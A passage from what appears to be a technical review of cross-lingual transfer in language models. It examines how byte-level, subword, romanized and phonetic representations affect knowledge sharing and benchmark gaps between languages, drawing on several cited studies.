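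Of these comparisons, this one shows the clearest narrowing of a gap but is also the least controlled. Aleph Alpha matched neither the training data nor the computation. The model built from scratch was trained on nearly four trillion words, and Llama 3.1 on about twelve trillion. The converted model was trained on another 154 billion words. The company had prepared German text for both byte-level models, and German made up 7 per cent of their training mix. It didn't train Llama further on the same text with the original tokenizer. In the work on Bolmo, a control of that kind accounted for most of the apparent improvement on multilingual character tasks. Better German data could explain much of the narrowing here too. English and German also share an alphabet, so the result can't show whether byte models narrow gaps between scripts.

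### Facts that stay in one language

Ordinary task scores mix what a model learned from a language's own text with what it carried over from another. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* separates the two with 2,048 invented facts, such as one about a made-up company that sells silver-plated bicycles. The researchers added texts about each fact to the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and estimated how much each exposure had helped:

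$$acc_A(f)=\alpha+\beta_A N_A(f)+\beta_B N_B(f)+\varepsilon,\qquad CL_{eq}^{B\to A}=100\cdot\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, and $acc_A$ is the accuracy on questions in language A. Suppose 100 Arabic texts about a fact raise accuracy on Arabic questions by four points, and 100 English texts raise it by half a point. An English text is then worth one eighth as much as an Arabic one, and the score is 12.5 per cent. The study averages the scores for the two directions. These are the results for models with 360 million parameters, where scores slightly below zero mean no measurable sharing:

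| Languages | Treatment of the text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Russian | None | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | None | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | Arabic words replaced with English equivalents | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | The same, with the dictionary shuffled | 3.0% |
| English and Arabic | Arabic rewritten in Latin letters | −0.3% |
| Two copies of English | Separate tokens for each copy | −2.6% |
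| Two copies of English | Half of each token's embedding shared | 82.7% |

The two copies of English are the most informative case. They have the same grammar, words and divisions between tokens, but each has its own set of tokens. Neither copy is more fragmented than the other, yet the model kept its knowledge of the two entirely separate. A model with seven billion parameters did no better. Uneven fragmentation therefore isn't necessary for this failure to share knowledge.

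The result with replaced words supports the same conclusion. The Arabic text kept its own word order and grammar but used English tokens for its words. Knowledge passed between the languages far more easily, even though the text became about 30 per cent longer in tokens. In Russian, the same replacement raised the score to 23.3 per cent. The shared tokens had to have the same meaning in both languages, since shuffling the dictionary removed most of the gain. Training the model to give matching English and Arabic passages similar internal representations raised the score only to 2.5 per cent, so alignment did little for transfer here either.

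The researchers suggest using their score to test byte-level models, but they did not run that test. Their results give little reason to expect bytes alone to solve the problem for English and Arabic, whose letters have no bytes in common. Rewriting Arabic in Latin letters gave the two languages common symbols but did not help, though that experiment still used subword tokens. A single byte has little meaning in any language, so the layers of a byte-level model have to build the words in both languages before they can match them. It is unknown whether this makes the matching easier.

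### Romanized and phonetic text

Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, changed the script for the whole of training. Their models learned eight languages in four pairs: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. One version was trained on the usual scripts, another on romanized text and a third on the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which writes words by their sounds. Each version had its own subword tokenizer with 100,000 entries. The Hindi and Urdu sentences for "the book is very good" look entirely different in their usual scripts, but in Latin letters both are "kitaab bahut achchhii hai".

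Romanization also shortens the input. In their usual scripts, Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam needed about three times as many tokens as in Latin letters. The same words came to 50 billion training tokens in the usual scripts and 33 billion in each of the other two versions. Comparing the usual scripts with romanized text therefore can't separate the effect of script from that of segmentation.

The phonetic version helps with this because its texts were about as short as the romanized ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest models, with about a billion parameters, for XNLI in four languages that were missing from pretraining:

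| Language | Usual script | Phonetic | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 66.2 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Arabic | 65.6 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| Greek | 68.4 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| French | 72.3 | 69.1 | 78.3 |

Romanized text helped all four languages, while phonetic text made no difference for Arabic and made French worse. If shorter sequences were the main benefit, the romanized and phonetic models should have improved by similar amounts, so the choice of symbols matters beyond sequence length. However, the automatic conversion to IPA makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, which may have lowered the phonetic models' scores by several points.

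Romanization seems to help more when languages have related words. Bengali, which is related to Hindi, gained most. Greek gained least and has no close relative among the eight training languages. Arabic has none either, but Urdu has borrowed many Arabic words. This may also explain why Latin letters helped here but did not help facts transfer between English and Arabic, which have few words in common. The tasks also differ, since deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires less specific knowledge than recalling a fact about an invented company. The number of shared tokens alone doesn't predict the gains. Hindi and Urdu shared more tokens in phonetic text than in romanized text, but the largest models' XNLI scores for these languages were slightly higher with romanization.

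The timing of romanization also matters. When Zhang and colleagues took the largest model trained on the usual scripts and fine-tuned it on romanized examples, its Hindi score on XNLI fell from 76.6 to 65.6. The model had learned to connect meanings with Devanagari tokens, and brief fine-tuning did not connect those meanings with Latin tokens.

The two studies suggest that transfer depends more on whether languages share meaningful units than on how finely the tokenizer divides their words. Bytes provide such units for English and Spanish, but hardly any for English and Hindi. Researchers could test whether shared letters improve transfer by training a byte-level model on romanized text, alongside the control described earlier that gives each language its own byte values.

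### Whether languages improve together

Romanization doesn't change English text, but English improved as much as most of the other languages. In the largest models, its XNLI score rose by 2.6 points, compared with 2.5 for Hindi, 1.8 for Russian and 1.4 for Tamil. In the smallest models, Hindi gained 5.2 points and English 3.1, so the gap between them narrowed. English may benefit because the other languages no longer need vocabulary entries for their own scripts, or because the model learns more from text in those languages.

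ByT5's results are similar, since its advantage or disadvantage on each test was about the same in every language. The main exception is BLT, whose gains in translation into English were concentrated in languages with fewer resources and non-Latin scripts. The evidence therefore suggests that byte models change performance across languages generally rather than greatly narrowing the gaps between them, though languages that the token vocabulary handled worst do catch up somewhat.

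*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that, in subword models, the languages with the least training text were the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, so these languages may also be the most affected by a switch to bytes. But giving them a larger share of the tokenizer's training text made predictions in those languages worse in every case tested. Neither a low score in such a language nor a gain from using bytes therefore shows that the problem was too few vocabulary entries.

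The same study recommends reporting bits per sentence on translated texts. None of the main comparisons of BLT, H-Net or Aleph Alpha's models reports this for each language. Measuring it for a multilingual BLT and its subword counterpart would show whether the gap in prediction between languages narrows, without fine-tuning or reference translations affecting the result.
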